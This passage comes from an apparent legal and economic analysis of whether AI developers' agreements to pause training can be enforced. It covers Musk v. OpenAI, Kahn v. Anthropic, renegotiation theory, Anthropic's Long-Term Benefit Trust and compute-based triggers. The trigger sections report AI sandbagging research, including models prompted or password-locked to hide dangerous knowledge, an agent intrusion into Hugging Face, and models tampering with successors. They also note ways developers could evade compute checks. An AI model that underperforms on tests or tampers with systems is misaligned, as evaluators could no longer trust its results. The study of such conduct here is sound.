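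A member of the public would have a weaker claim than the rival, having neither dealt with OpenAI nor changed any plans because of the Charter. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of the Charter could argue more persuasively that she relied on it, but a judge would probably award her money for the lost salary, which would not stop OpenAI from competing. Although the Charter uses the word "commit", quite possibly nobody could enforce its promise as a contract. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit parent have separate powers under charity law.

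### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) tried to design a promise to humanity that a court would enforce. A developer would agree to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, long before it had any prospect of earning them. The share would rise in brackets, like an income tax, as the developer's profits grew relative to world economic output.

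| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket to be given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the proposal's main example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the rest, or about $488 billion in all.

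The paper proposes to satisfy the consideration requirement by having the company contract with the body that will distribute the money. That body could promise in return to set up programmes and publicise the company's generosity, which would make the arrangement an ordinary exchange. If it promised nothing, the lenient rule for charitable pledges would apply. Courts in California and New York require some actual reliance on the pledge, but the work of setting up the distributor should be enough.

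O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts assess whether directors met their duties by what the directors could expect when they made a decision. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. At a 10% annual discount rate, the promise costs about $650 million when the company signs it. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015, which is generous but not absurd. They compare the clause to stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but nobody could have called them excessive when the company granted them.

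This is a good defence of the Windfall Clause, but it depends on the payment being unlikely. A pausing agreement costs a developer money from the first day, and costs the most for the developer closest to winning, so directors who signed one could not tell a court that they had given up very little. Even for the Windfall Clause, the argument weakens as a company's chance of a windfall rises. At a 20% chance instead of 1%, the same promise would cost about $13 billion.

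Stockholders might also later challenge a contract that was proper when signed. The authors expect Delaware judges to protect the distributor, as an innocent outsider with a contractual right, if stockholders try to block the payments. But Genesis was also an outsider with a signed contract, and the court in *Omnicare* did not protect it. The distributor's safest argument may be that the stockholders sued too late, since they probably have only three years from the signing to challenge the contract.

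Remedies are a more serious problem. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, also concludes that consideration and directors' duties are not real obstacles. An English court would not enforce a bare promise to donate, but the parties can avoid this problem by signing a deed, a formal document that binds without consideration. The analysis casts much more doubt on whether the distributor could recover anything valuable after a breach. For instance, a developer might transfer its most promising system to another company in the same group before the profits arrived, and English courts might not stop it because they tend to read duties of good faith narrowly.

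The distributor would then have to prove the value of profits not yet earned. The parties could agree in advance how to calculate them, but *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that a court might strike out that term as a penalty clause. They could leave the figure to a panel of experts, but the developer might insist on experts who doubted that AI would ever produce a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the Windfall Clause probably cannot stop a company determined to flout it.

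### Musk v. OpenAI

No court has ruled on a Windfall Clause, but a dispute over whether OpenAI broke its founding promises has reached a jury. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court, claiming OpenAI had broken a founding agreement. He withdrew that case and sued in federal court that August.

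By the time of the trial in 2026, Musk's case rested mainly on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had taken money given for a charitable purpose, used it for something else and made themselves rich. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, of helping them. He wanted a court to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, and to undo its 2025 restructuring. He also sought up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), or $150 billion, according to The Free Press Journal.

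OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his money without conditions and that no binding agreement required OpenAI to remain purely a nonprofit, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

The court never decided who was right, because nine jurors unanimously found on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors found that any harm to him occurred before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the remaining claim. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according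 to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The Decoder reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. In July, International Business Times still reported only that he had vowed to appeal. It described a separate appeal, by xAI in a trade secrets case, as already under way.

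Time limits on suing apply to every kind of claim, but they are especially awkward for general promises because it can be hard to say when one was broken. If a developer promises to train no model above a given size before January and then trains one, it breaks the promise on a particular day. OpenAI, by contrast, changed over several years. Musk said he understood how much only in 2023, while OpenAI said he should have known far earlier. A plaintiff in this position may be unable to show a breach at the first sign of change, yet may miss the deadline by waiting for proof.

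Musk was better placed than almost anyone to bring such a case, because he was a founder, a major donor and one of the richest people in the world. He also tried to stop the restructuring before the trial with a preliminary injunction, a remedy the judge called "extraordinary and rarely granted".

### Twenty times more usage

A lawsuit over a much more modest promise has so far done better in court. Anthropic sells subscriptions to its AI model, Claude. The Pro plan costs about $20 a month, and Anthropic's website promised that two Max plans, at $100 and $200 a month, gave five times and twenty times more usage than Pro. Karl Kahn sued in June 2026 (*Kahn v Anthropic PBC*, 2026), and by September Solomon Smith, a computer-science student, had joined him. They hope to represent thousands of other subscribers.

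The two men say that the multiples hold only within each five-hour session, because a weekly cap also applies. They calculated that, for one Claude model, subscribers to the $200 plan got about six times the weekly usage of Pro subscribers, and those on the $100 plan about three and a half times. Anthropic answered that it had never promised a fixed amount (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*). It argued that reasonable customers would take the figures to mean usage per session.

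On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to dismiss the main claims, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). According to the most detailed account, Infobae's *Juez permitió seguir una demanda contra Anthropic por la publicidad* (2026), Tse thought customers could reasonably expect five or twenty times more usage over a month because they pay by the month. Anthropic's explanation of the session limits was two hyperlinks away from the main sales pages, and customers could subscribe without reading it.

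The breach of contract claim survived because Anthropic's terms refer customers to the ordering process for details, so the sales pages may be part of the contract. Claims for negligent misrepresentation and under California's consumer protection law also went forward, except for Kahn's consumer protection claim. The judge dismissed that claim, with permission to amend it, because Kahn had not explained what kind of programming he used Claude for.

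Anthropic may still win, because this was an early ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Tse also threw out two claims because the plaintiffs had not shown that they could seek an order changing Anthropic's marketing. They had kept their subscriptions after learning about the limits, and they did not explain why money would be inadequate. He rejected their complaint that Anthropic had acted unfairly by changing the limits in the middle of a billing period, because its terms allowed this. A company can therefore make a specific promise and still reserve the right to change what it delivers.

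### Customers and humanity

Kahn and Smith had little trouble meeting the requirements that a general promise fails. There was consideration because they had paid for their subscriptions, and they had standing because they were parties to the contract. The promise they sued on was ambiguous only about which period a number applied to, and a judge can settle that by asking how a reasonable customer would read it. By contrast, a judge could not determine from OpenAI's Charter how much help OpenAI owed a competitor.

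A developer could try to give a promise of restraint the same legal strength by writing it into its customers' contracts. Each subscription might include a promise not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computation before a stated date. This would solve the problems of consideration, definiteness and standing, and create millions of potential plaintiffs.

But it would not deter much. A subscriber whose chatbot works as well as before has lost little or nothing when the developer trains a bigger one, and may be glad to have it. Even if a court ordered the developer to refund three months' fees to a million subscribers paying $200 a month, the bill would be $600 million. A developer expecting to earn tens of billions from winning the race could treat that as a cost of doing business. Customers would also struggle to obtain an injunction, as Kahn and Smith did over mere advertising.

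The people with the most to lose from a reckless race are mostly members of the public, who cannot sue. Customers can sue but have little reason to. A rival developer that signed the pausing agreement is better placed to enforce it than either group, because it gave a promise in return, can insist on specific numbers and dates, and is seriously harmed by a breach. But it will enforce the agreement only as long as it still wants the pause.

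## Contracts that the parties can cancel or rewrite

The developers that signed the pausing agreement hold the right to damages or an injunction, and they may give it up. A contract therefore protects each developer if the other changes its mind, but doesn't protect anyone if both do.

Suppose the contract between developers A and B sets damages of 24, which a court awards and collects one time in four, so a developer that breaks the contract expects to pay 6. Then a technical advance makes the technology more valuable. If both race, each now gets 4, and people outside the two companies lose 20. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other still gets 0.

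| | A | B | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Both race | 4 | 4 | −20 | −12 |

The contract still deters a lone racer, who would expect 8 − 6 = 2, less than the 3 it gets by holding back. If one developer raced anyway, the other would do better to hold back and expect 6 in damages than to race for 4. But both developers prefer racing together for 4 each to holding back for 3 each, so they sign a release from the contract. Racing no longer breaches the contract, so neither owes damages. Damages of 24 million or a court that caught every breach would have made no difference. The developers gain 2 between them, while everyone else loses 20.

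One developer can also pay the other to cancel the contract. If the advance gave A 7 and B only 1 when both raced, B would not cancel for nothing, but A could pay B 3 to agree, leaving each with 4. Ignoring bargaining costs, the two can agree on a price whenever racing would earn them more in total than the 6 they earn by holding back.

### A clause against changes

The developers might try to prevent this by adding a clause that forbids any change to their contract. New York's highest court gave the best-known judicial answer to such clauses in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919). The company had sent Beatty to the Yukon to investigate mining claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and required any waiver or change of its terms to be in writing. Beatty bought a share in some other claims, which the company later decided it needed. Its president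 and general manager had agreed to the purchase, but not in writing.

The company relied on the clause to claim Beatty's profits, and it lost. "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other," Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in the opinion, which is on the New York Courts website. The court awarded Beatty $27,300 and a block of shares.

Cardozo's statement went further than the case required, because the clause only dictated the form of a change. Courts have since become more willing to enforce such clauses. American legislation on sales of goods allows them, and the UK Supreme Court upheld one in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018). But even under such a clause, the two developers can release each other in writing. In *Rodgers v. Rodgers* (1923), Cardozo's court saw no reason why parties could not cancel a contract altogether if nobody had broken it and both still had something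 left to do under it.

Under the Restatement, too, parties cannot give up by agreement their power to change their duties to each other. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, looked for English and American cases in which someone had asked a court to enforce a complete ban on changing a two-party contract, and found none. The rule therefore rests on general statements and on cases about formalities, but a developer would be unwise to rely on a court departing from it.

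Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that the rule letting parties modify their contracts deprives them of a useful way to commit themselves. Lawyers usually think of a contract as binding each party to the other, but Jolls pointed out that two parties may also want to bind themselves jointly, so that they cannot later change the contract even if both want to. She proposed that the law let at least sophisticated parties write contracts that they cannot modify.

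### Commitments that become inefficient

It can make sense to stop two people from doing something they both want. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) illustrates this with a school exam. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier if she cancelled the test. But if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they will not study, so the test has to go ahead even though it no longer serves any purpose by then.

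Lending has the same problem. In another of their examples, a bad project needs a dollar now and another dollar later, and it pays back between one and two dollars at the end, say $1.50. Nobody should start this project, because it loses 50 cents. But once the lender has spent the first dollar, a second dollar brings in $1.50, so the lender will provide it. Entrepreneurs with bad projects know this, so they apply for loans. A threat to cut them off is credible only if the lender has no second dollar to lend and other lenders know too little about the project to step in.

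Dewatripont and Maskin give two general reasons why parties come to want a different contract. The parties may learn something new, as A and B did when the technical advance arrived, or somebody may do something that cannot be undone, as the pupils did by studying. If the original contract could cover every eventuality, the power to renegotiate can only hurt the parties, because they could have written any useful change into the contract at the start.

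In Dewatripont's 1988 model, a firm promises its workers large severance payments to deter a competitor from entering its market. The payments would make dismissals expensive, so the competitor expects the firm to keep producing at full volume and may stay away. If the competitor enters anyway and cannot easily leave, the payments have failed to deter it, and the firm and its workers would both gain by cancelling them and sharing the savings. A competitor that foresees the cancellation will not be deterred.

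Private information can preserve the commitment in Dewatripont's model. If the firm knows something about its profits that the workers do not, they will find it harder to agree on new terms, and the delay may be enough to keep the competitor out. Evans and Reiche (2014), in *Contract Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, show that private information can protect some contracts completely. In their example, a buyer can spend 0.5 in advance to make a product more valuable to him. If the seller sets the terms afterwards, the buyer gains only about 0.42 from spending the money, so he doesn't spend it. A contract signed beforehand can give him enough to make the spending worthwhile. The seller can propose new terms after seeing the buyer's order, but he tends to order as if he valued the product less than he does. She therefore never learns enough to improve on the original contract, so she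 offers it again.

A and B have no such protection, because each can see that the other would gain from a release. They would need a renegotiation-proof contract, one they won't both want to change later. They could easily write one by agreeing to pause until racing would earn them more than 3 each. But that pause would end on the day of the technical advance, when the public most needed it to continue.

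### Contracts with employees and monitors

A developer could instead try to commit itself through an employee. It might promise its chief executive a large bonus for every year without a major training run, so that the decision-maker gains from restraint even when the company would gain from racing. Michael Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether such a contract can influence a rival who cannot see it. In the developers' original game, A does better by racing no matter what B does, so A's owners would secretly give their executive a contract that rewards racing. B can work this out, so it will ignore whatever contract A claims to have signed. Katz allowed for exceptions, such as when an executive's dislike of risk keeps the owners from fully passing on their own incentives.

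Publishing the contract does not help if the company and the executive can later replace it. Davis makes this point about price wars. A firm may hire managers who earn more by driving out competitors than by making a profit, but once the price war becomes expensive, the owners have a reason to rewrite the managers' contracts.

Monitoring has a related drawback, because the people who check on a promise may also be able to waive it. *Promises, Promises…* (Carrillo and Dewatripont, 2001) models someone who promises to work hard and must pay a monitor who catches him shirking. The monitor can check on him only when they meet, but they can also renegotiate whenever they meet. They do best to fix a moderate number of meetings in advance, because he would never be caught if they didn't meet, and they would renegotiate everything if they met constantly. A joint committee that met monthly to verify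 a pause would likewise give the developers a regular chance to end it. An outside inspector without authority to change the agreement would be safer.

### Whether courts should enforce a ban on changes

If courts enforced no-modification clauses, as Jolls wanted, A and B's release would have no legal force. Either developer could sign it, hold back anyway and sue the other for racing. With expected damages of 6, restraint would remain the better choice for each, whatever the other did. Jolls's reform could therefore preserve the pause in this example, even though both developers would prefer that both race.

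The parties might still get around such a clause. Davis points out that they can disguise a change as a separate transaction, and that a party that fears retaliation may not enforce the clause. Someone also has to sue, so A and B could ignore the clause if they trusted each other not to, perhaps because they had other valuable business together. They could also merge, which would leave nobody on the other side of the contract.

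Another objection is that enforcement can be bad for the parties as a group. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, considers an employer who hires a worker with no savings for a job in two stages. In one of Schmitz's examples, each stage earns 6 if it succeeds. Hard work costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. The employer cannot see how hard he works, so she has to offer a bonus of 2.5 for success to get him to work hard in a single stage.

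She would like to threaten the worker with no bonus in the second stage if the first stage fails. That would make success in the first stage more valuable to him, so she could pay him less for it. After a failure, though, she would rather offer the bonus, because she expects 2.8 from the second stage with it (80% of 3.5) and 2.4 without it (40% of 6). The worker wants the bonus too, so they rewrite the contract.

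| | Employer | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts enforce the ban on changes | 6.32 | 1 | 7.32 |
| Courts do not enforce it | 5.6 | 2 | 7.6 |

Enforcement lets the employer carry out her threat. She gains 0.72, the worker loses 1, and the job produces less. Schmitz concludes that courts should not always enforce such clauses, even when rational, fully informed people have agreed to them.

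But Schmitz also describes a case where enforcement helps, in which the employer could drop the job and take on another project worth 6 to her. If courts will not enforce the ban, she takes the other project, because hiring the worker would give her only 5.6, and he gets nothing. If courts will enforce it, she hires him, because that gives her 6.32, and their combined payoff rises from 6 to 7.32. Which rule is better depends on what the parties would do without the contract.

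The more familiar argument for letting people change their contracts is that nobody can foresee everything. Schmitz replies that this does not justify refusing to enforce a clause that forbids changes, since parties who want flexibility can leave it out. This answer works if the only choice is between a contract that can always change and one that never can. Davis adds that parties may want something in between, which is hard to draft. For example, they might want to allow changes after an "unusually severe" downturn without being able to say in advance what would count as one.

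A pausing agreement would soon face this problem. Suppose it forbids training runs above a stated amount of computation, and better algorithms then make smaller runs just as dangerous. The developers would need to lower the limit, which a complete ban on changes would prevent. They could instead allow only changes that tighten the pause, but they might then disagree about whether a new safety test tightened it or created a loophole.

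Davis doubts that there is much demand for unchangeable contracts, because businesses do not seem to use the other legal means of creating them. That inference is reasonable for ordinary trade, where the parties bear most of the losses from a bad decision, but it applies much less to a pause. Schmitz's model has no outsiders who might get hurt, whereas the best reason to block A and B's release is that other people would lose 20.

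*Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, claims that a contract can be protected from renegotiation without any change in the law. The paper starts with a firm that pays an employee by results so that she will work hard. Once she has done the work, but before the results are in, both would like to replace the risky bonus with a fixed salary. If she expects this, she has no reason to work hard.

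Under a contract designed by Attar and colleagues, an employee who is offered new terms can privately report the offer to a computer program, which tosses a coin and shows the result only to her. Depending on the toss, her original contract becomes better or worse for her, and she accepts the firm's offer only if it became worse. This makes renegotiation so expensive for the firm that it never makes an offer, and the employee works hard because she knows that her bonus will not be renegotiated. The program discloses the messages and the toss only if the original contract takes effect, so the firm cannot tailor its offer to them. Attar and colleagues also wrote a working version for a blockchain.

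This is an ingenious answer to a problem that economists had generally thought unavoidable. But the main model has one firm and one employee, whose effort the firm cannot see, and the result depends on the employee being better off if she resists a bad offer. That situation is very different from one in which two developers openly agree that they would both gain by racing.

### Giving an outsider a veto

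Although the law doesn't let A and B give up their power to change a contract between themselves, it lets them bind themselves to a third party. Under section 311 of the Restatement, a contract may provide that the parties cannot change an intended beneficiary's rights, and courts will respect that term. Without such a term, the parties can change those rights until the beneficiary relies on the promise, sues on it, or accepts it at a party's request. England's 1999 Act has similar rules, but they don't apply if the contract reserves a right to make changes.

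A and B could therefore give a charity a right to be paid 10 if they ended the pause. A release would then need the charity's consent as well as theirs. The developers gain 2 by racing, so they would not pay 10. But the charity receives nothing if the pause continues, so it might accept 1 to waive its claim, like the third party in Schelling's story of the house. Dewatripont and Maskin expect the parties to bribe any outsider who is not "incorruptible" whenever the contract requires something inefficient from the parties' point of view.

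A charity that cared about the 20 the public would lose should refuse any offer the developers could afford. But its trustees might convince themselves that the race was coming anyway and that they could do some good with the money. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a market may develop for third parties known for their integrity if incorruptibility is valuable enough. An organisation that expected to guard many agreements would lose future business if it took money to let the parties out of one.

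An escrow agent is a weaker safeguard. It holds money or documents for two parties and hands them over when certain conditions are met. If each developer deposited 24 with a bank, neither could claim to have no money after a breach, so q would rise. But escrow agreements normally tell the agent to follow the parties' joint instructions. If A and B both ask for their deposits back, the bank has to return them. Requiring someone else's signature would prevent this, but the developers could then try to pay that person to sign.

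More signatories can also make an agreement harder to change. Davis gives the example of government bonds whose main terms can change only if every bondholder agrees. Each bondholder can refuse or demand a large share of the gain, and no bankruptcy court can overrule that bondholder, as one could if the borrower were a company. An agreement to pause among ten developers would be harder to cancel than one between two, because a single company that still wanted the pause could keep it in force. But if the technical advance meant that all ten would be better off ending the pause, they would all agree to cancel it.

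Davis's own proposal is a trust with a great many beneficiaries. The parties promise to give the trust whatever they gain by modifying their contract. A and B would then owe it the 2 they gained by racing, so they would have no reason to cancel the pause. One charity may be easy to buy off, but buying off thousands of people one by one would cost far more than 2. In English law, beneficiaries can end a trust early if they are all adults and all agree, but it is practically impossible for a group of that size to meet both conditions.

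The weak point is the trustee, who can often settle claims on the beneficiaries' behalf. A trustee whose only duty is to enrich them might think it right to accept a small payment, since the beneficiaries get nothing while the pause lasts. The trust deed would have to rule this out. The developers could also dispute how much they had gained. Davis found no sign that anyone had used this technique, so no court has had to decide whether it is valid.

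A developer could also write the pause into its corporate charter. In Delaware, the board has to propose a change to the charter and the stockholders have to approve it, normally by a majority of the votes. The charter can require a larger majority, but the people voting would still be those who stand to profit from the race. To give an outsider a say, the company would have to issue them a special class of stock and require that class's consent to any change.

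Even then the wording matters, because a company can sometimes remove a term from its charter by merging with another company. In *Elliott Associates v Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave a class of stockholders a vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights, because the charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Under an earlier ruling, stockholders whose charter lacked those words had no such vote.

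### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In September 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help the company balance its public mission against its stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's charter gives the Trust a special class of stock, Class T, that nobody else can hold. This stock lets the Trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised more money, until the Trust chose a majority of the board, within four years at the latest. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors.

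The Trust is a purpose trust, which means it pursues a stated aim and has no individual beneficiaries, so nobody can end it by buying them out. But somebody must be able to enforce it, and Anthropic gave that power to itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. Neither the public nor a rival developer can sue to enforce it.

According to the 2023 announcement, Anthropic expected to make most changes by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But the trustees cannot block every change. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and included what it called failsafe provisions, which allow a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority increases as the Trust gains power over the board. The announcement did not give the percentages,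 which determine how secure the Trust is. A 95% requirement would let a small group of stockholders protect it, while a two-thirds requirement might let a few large investors decide whether it survives.

Without the failsafe, nobody could correct trustees who became incompetent or pursued some private cause, because trustees choose their own successors. But it also lets the people with the largest financial interest in winning a race remove the arrangement meant to restrain them, if enough of them agree.

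The Trust also never promised a pause. It can choose directors, who can approve a race or release a competitor from a pausing agreement if they think it right. The Trust makes it more likely that the people running Anthropic will take the danger seriously, but a rival that wanted a veto over ending a pause would have to ask for one in its own contract. It would also have to name an outsider to hold the veto, in case the rival later wanted to end the pause too.

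## Terms that a court cannot verify

Even if the agreement remains in force, a developer that still wants the pause has to prove that its rival broke the contract. Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court.

Suppose companies A and B agree that each will send strong researchers to a joint safety laboratory during a pause, but A sends weaker ones. B's staff can tell within a month of working beside them, and A's managers know because they chose them. Yet neither company could prove the breach in court. Everyone A sent has a doctorate and a full timesheet, and slow progress is normal in safety research. Even a manager at A who was willing to testify could offer a judge only an opinion about colleagues' talent.

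A court's power to compel evidence helps if somebody wrote the decision down. But in American federal courts, a plaintiff usually gets the other side's documents only after its complaint alleges facts that make the breach plausible. In the earlier example, the victim could prove six in ten of the breaches that were discovered. If it could prove only two in ten, q would fall from 0.25 to about 0.08, and the damages needed to deter a lone racer would rise from 8 to about 24.

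Compliance can be just as hard to prove. Even if a developer shows an inspector every training run it carried out, it cannot easily show that there were no others.

### Contracts with gaps

Even if a court could verify everything, no contract could describe every future situation. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, and Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, built a theory of incomplete contracts, which leave some situations open. They argue that in those situations the asset's owner decides what happens to it.

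This affects how much people invest beforehand. Suppose a power company could spend 3 on adapting its plant to a factory's needs, which would raise the two firms' joint earnings by 4. If they cannot describe the adaptation in a contract, they will bargain over the 4 afterwards. The power company will probably get about 2, which is less than it would spend, so it won't invest. If it owned the factory, it would keep all 4 and invest, although the factory's manager, now an employee, might work less hard.

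The data centre is the most important asset in a pausing agreement. Suppose a contract between developers A and B bans training new models but does not mention further training of old ones. A owns its chips, so it can start further training, and B has to go to court and argue that the ban covers it. Gaps therefore favour the developer that wants to race. The two could reverse this by handing their chips to a joint company that needs both signatures for any large job. But each could then demand payment for approving the other's harmless work.

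### Maskin and Tirole's reply

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) objected that gaps in a contract need not matter. The parties don't have to describe the future if they can foresee how much they might gain or lose. Once both know the facts, they can report them under a scheme that makes lying expensive. The court only has to check who reported what.

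In a simple scheme of this kind, a product will turn out to be worth either 10 or 14 to a buyer. Both he and the seller will know the value, but a judge will not. The contract requires the buyer to announce the value and pay that amount. If he announces 10, the seller may challenge him. If she does, he must pay a fine of 9, but he may then buy the product for 12. If he buys it, the seller receives both the fine and the price. If he refuses, she must also pay a fine of 9, and both fines go to an outsider.

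A buyer who lies about a product worth 14 would accept the offer at 12, because the purchase gains him 2. The fine leaves him with a net loss of 7, so he does better to tell the truth and break even. The seller has no reason to challenge an honest buyer, because he would refuse to pay 12 for a product worth 10, and she would be left with a fine and no sale.

Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that renegotiation can undo such schemes. If the lying buyer refuses the product at 12, it is still worth 14 to him, so he and the seller can trade it privately, perhaps for 7. He then loses 2 overall instead of 7. The seller also loses 2, whereas she would have received 10 by letting the lie pass, so she won't challenge him and he can lie safely. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* and Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) showed that in sufficiently complex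 situations, parties who cannot rule out renegotiation may do hardly better with a contract than without one.

The scheme also depends on people responding calmly to fines. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) tested similar schemes in the laboratory and found that large fines provoked people to retaliate even against justified challenges. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) showed that truthful reporting can break down if the parties are even slightly unsure of the facts. Rival developers are usually far less sure than that about what happens in each other's laboratories, so a scheme that relies on shared knowledge is of little use to them.

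### Precise rules and vague standards

The developers could write a precise rule, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or a vague standard, such as a ban on training "unreasonably dangerous" models. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, distinguishes the two mainly by whether their content is set before or after people act. A rule takes more effort to write, and a standard takes more effort to apply because a judge has to decide what it prohibits.

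Merger agreements, for example, commonly let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect", a phrase that lawyers have argued over for decades. Delaware's courts first let a buyer out of a merger on this ground in *Akorn v Fresenius* (2018), after a full trial. The buyer had to prove its case. Likewise, a developer that wanted to stop a rival would have to prove that the rival's model met the contract's standard of danger. A contract could reverse this burden by requiring each developer to pause unless it shows that its own model is safe.

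A vague standard also makes courts more likely to penalise a developer that did nothing wrong. Let p be the probability that a developer that kept the agreement has to pay anyway. It then expects to pay pD even if it behaves, so breaking the agreement adds only (q − p)D to its bill. The condition for deterring a lone racer becomes:

**(q − p)D > 2.**

With q at 0.25 and p at 0.15, D must exceed 20 instead of 8. A precise rule keeps p low, but it also lets a developer see exactly where the limit is. A developer that stops just short of the limit, or finds a way around it, has not broken the contract and owes nothing.

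Drafters often combine precise and vague terms: they set a precise limit and also ban any arrangement meant to evade it. The vague ban then matters only for unusual conduct, but that includes whatever a developer determined to evade the limit will do.

### Four triggers for a pause

A pausing agreement needs an event that starts the pause or counts as a breach of it. If competition law allows rivals to make such an agreement at all, they have several possible events to choose from.

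| Trigger | Evidence | Who holds it | How to comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip logs, power records, cloud bills | The developer and its cloud provider | Split a run, or leave some stages out of the count |
| Dangerous-capability test | Scores and transcripts | The developer and any tester it admits | Test late or half-heartedly, or train the model to fail |
| Share of research done by AI | Code records, staff surveys | The developer | Have a person approve each step |
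| Release date | The product | Everyone | Use the model internally, or call the release a preview |

Compute, the number of operations used in training, is the easiest of the three internal measures to check. A training run on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, takes about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows the number of chips and how long they ran can therefore check whether the run stayed within a limit of 10²⁶ operations without seeing the model's code.

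But suppose the developer does two such runs, starting the second from the model the first produced. Each run is below the limit, but the final model took 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in total. The drafters can close this gap by counting everything that went into a model's predecessors, but then they have to decide whether to count failed experiments, or a larger model that wrote some of the training data. Developers also guard the figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

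A test of dangerous capabilities comes closer to measuring what people fear, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. A model can also score below its actual ability. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted language models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing well on general ones, and trained others to hide such knowledge unless the user gave a password.

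The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests AI models itself, argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. A contract could require outside tests at fixed points during training, so that a developer could not avoid a bad result by postponing a test.

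People who worry about AI systems improving themselves might want a contract's obligations to begin when AI does a certain share of a developer's research, but there is no agreed way to measure that share. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments. AI writes the code for 90 of them and suggests the idea for 30, and a person approves all 100. AI's share of the research is then 90%, 30% or zero, depending on whether the contract counts code, ideas or approvals. A developer close to the threshold could stay under it by rewriting its job descriptions, even if the work stayed the same.

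A breach of a release ban is the easiest to prove in court, because anyone can verify a release date. But the ban restrains developers the least, because it does not stop development or internal use. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, for instance if a model tampers with its successor. A compute limit seems the best starting point for a contract, because developers can define it in advance and an inspector can measure it. Developers would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, and a capability test run by outsiders could help them decide when.

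### Checking the chips

Engineers have proposed ways to check how a developer uses compute without revealing its secrets to rivals. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of its training runs, parts of which they could repeat.

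Sampling records makes inspection affordable. If a developer falsifies 1% of its records and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 95%. Such checks would raise q a great deal, but only for chips that the inspector knows about. A developer could register most of its data centres and train the forbidden model in an unregistered one.

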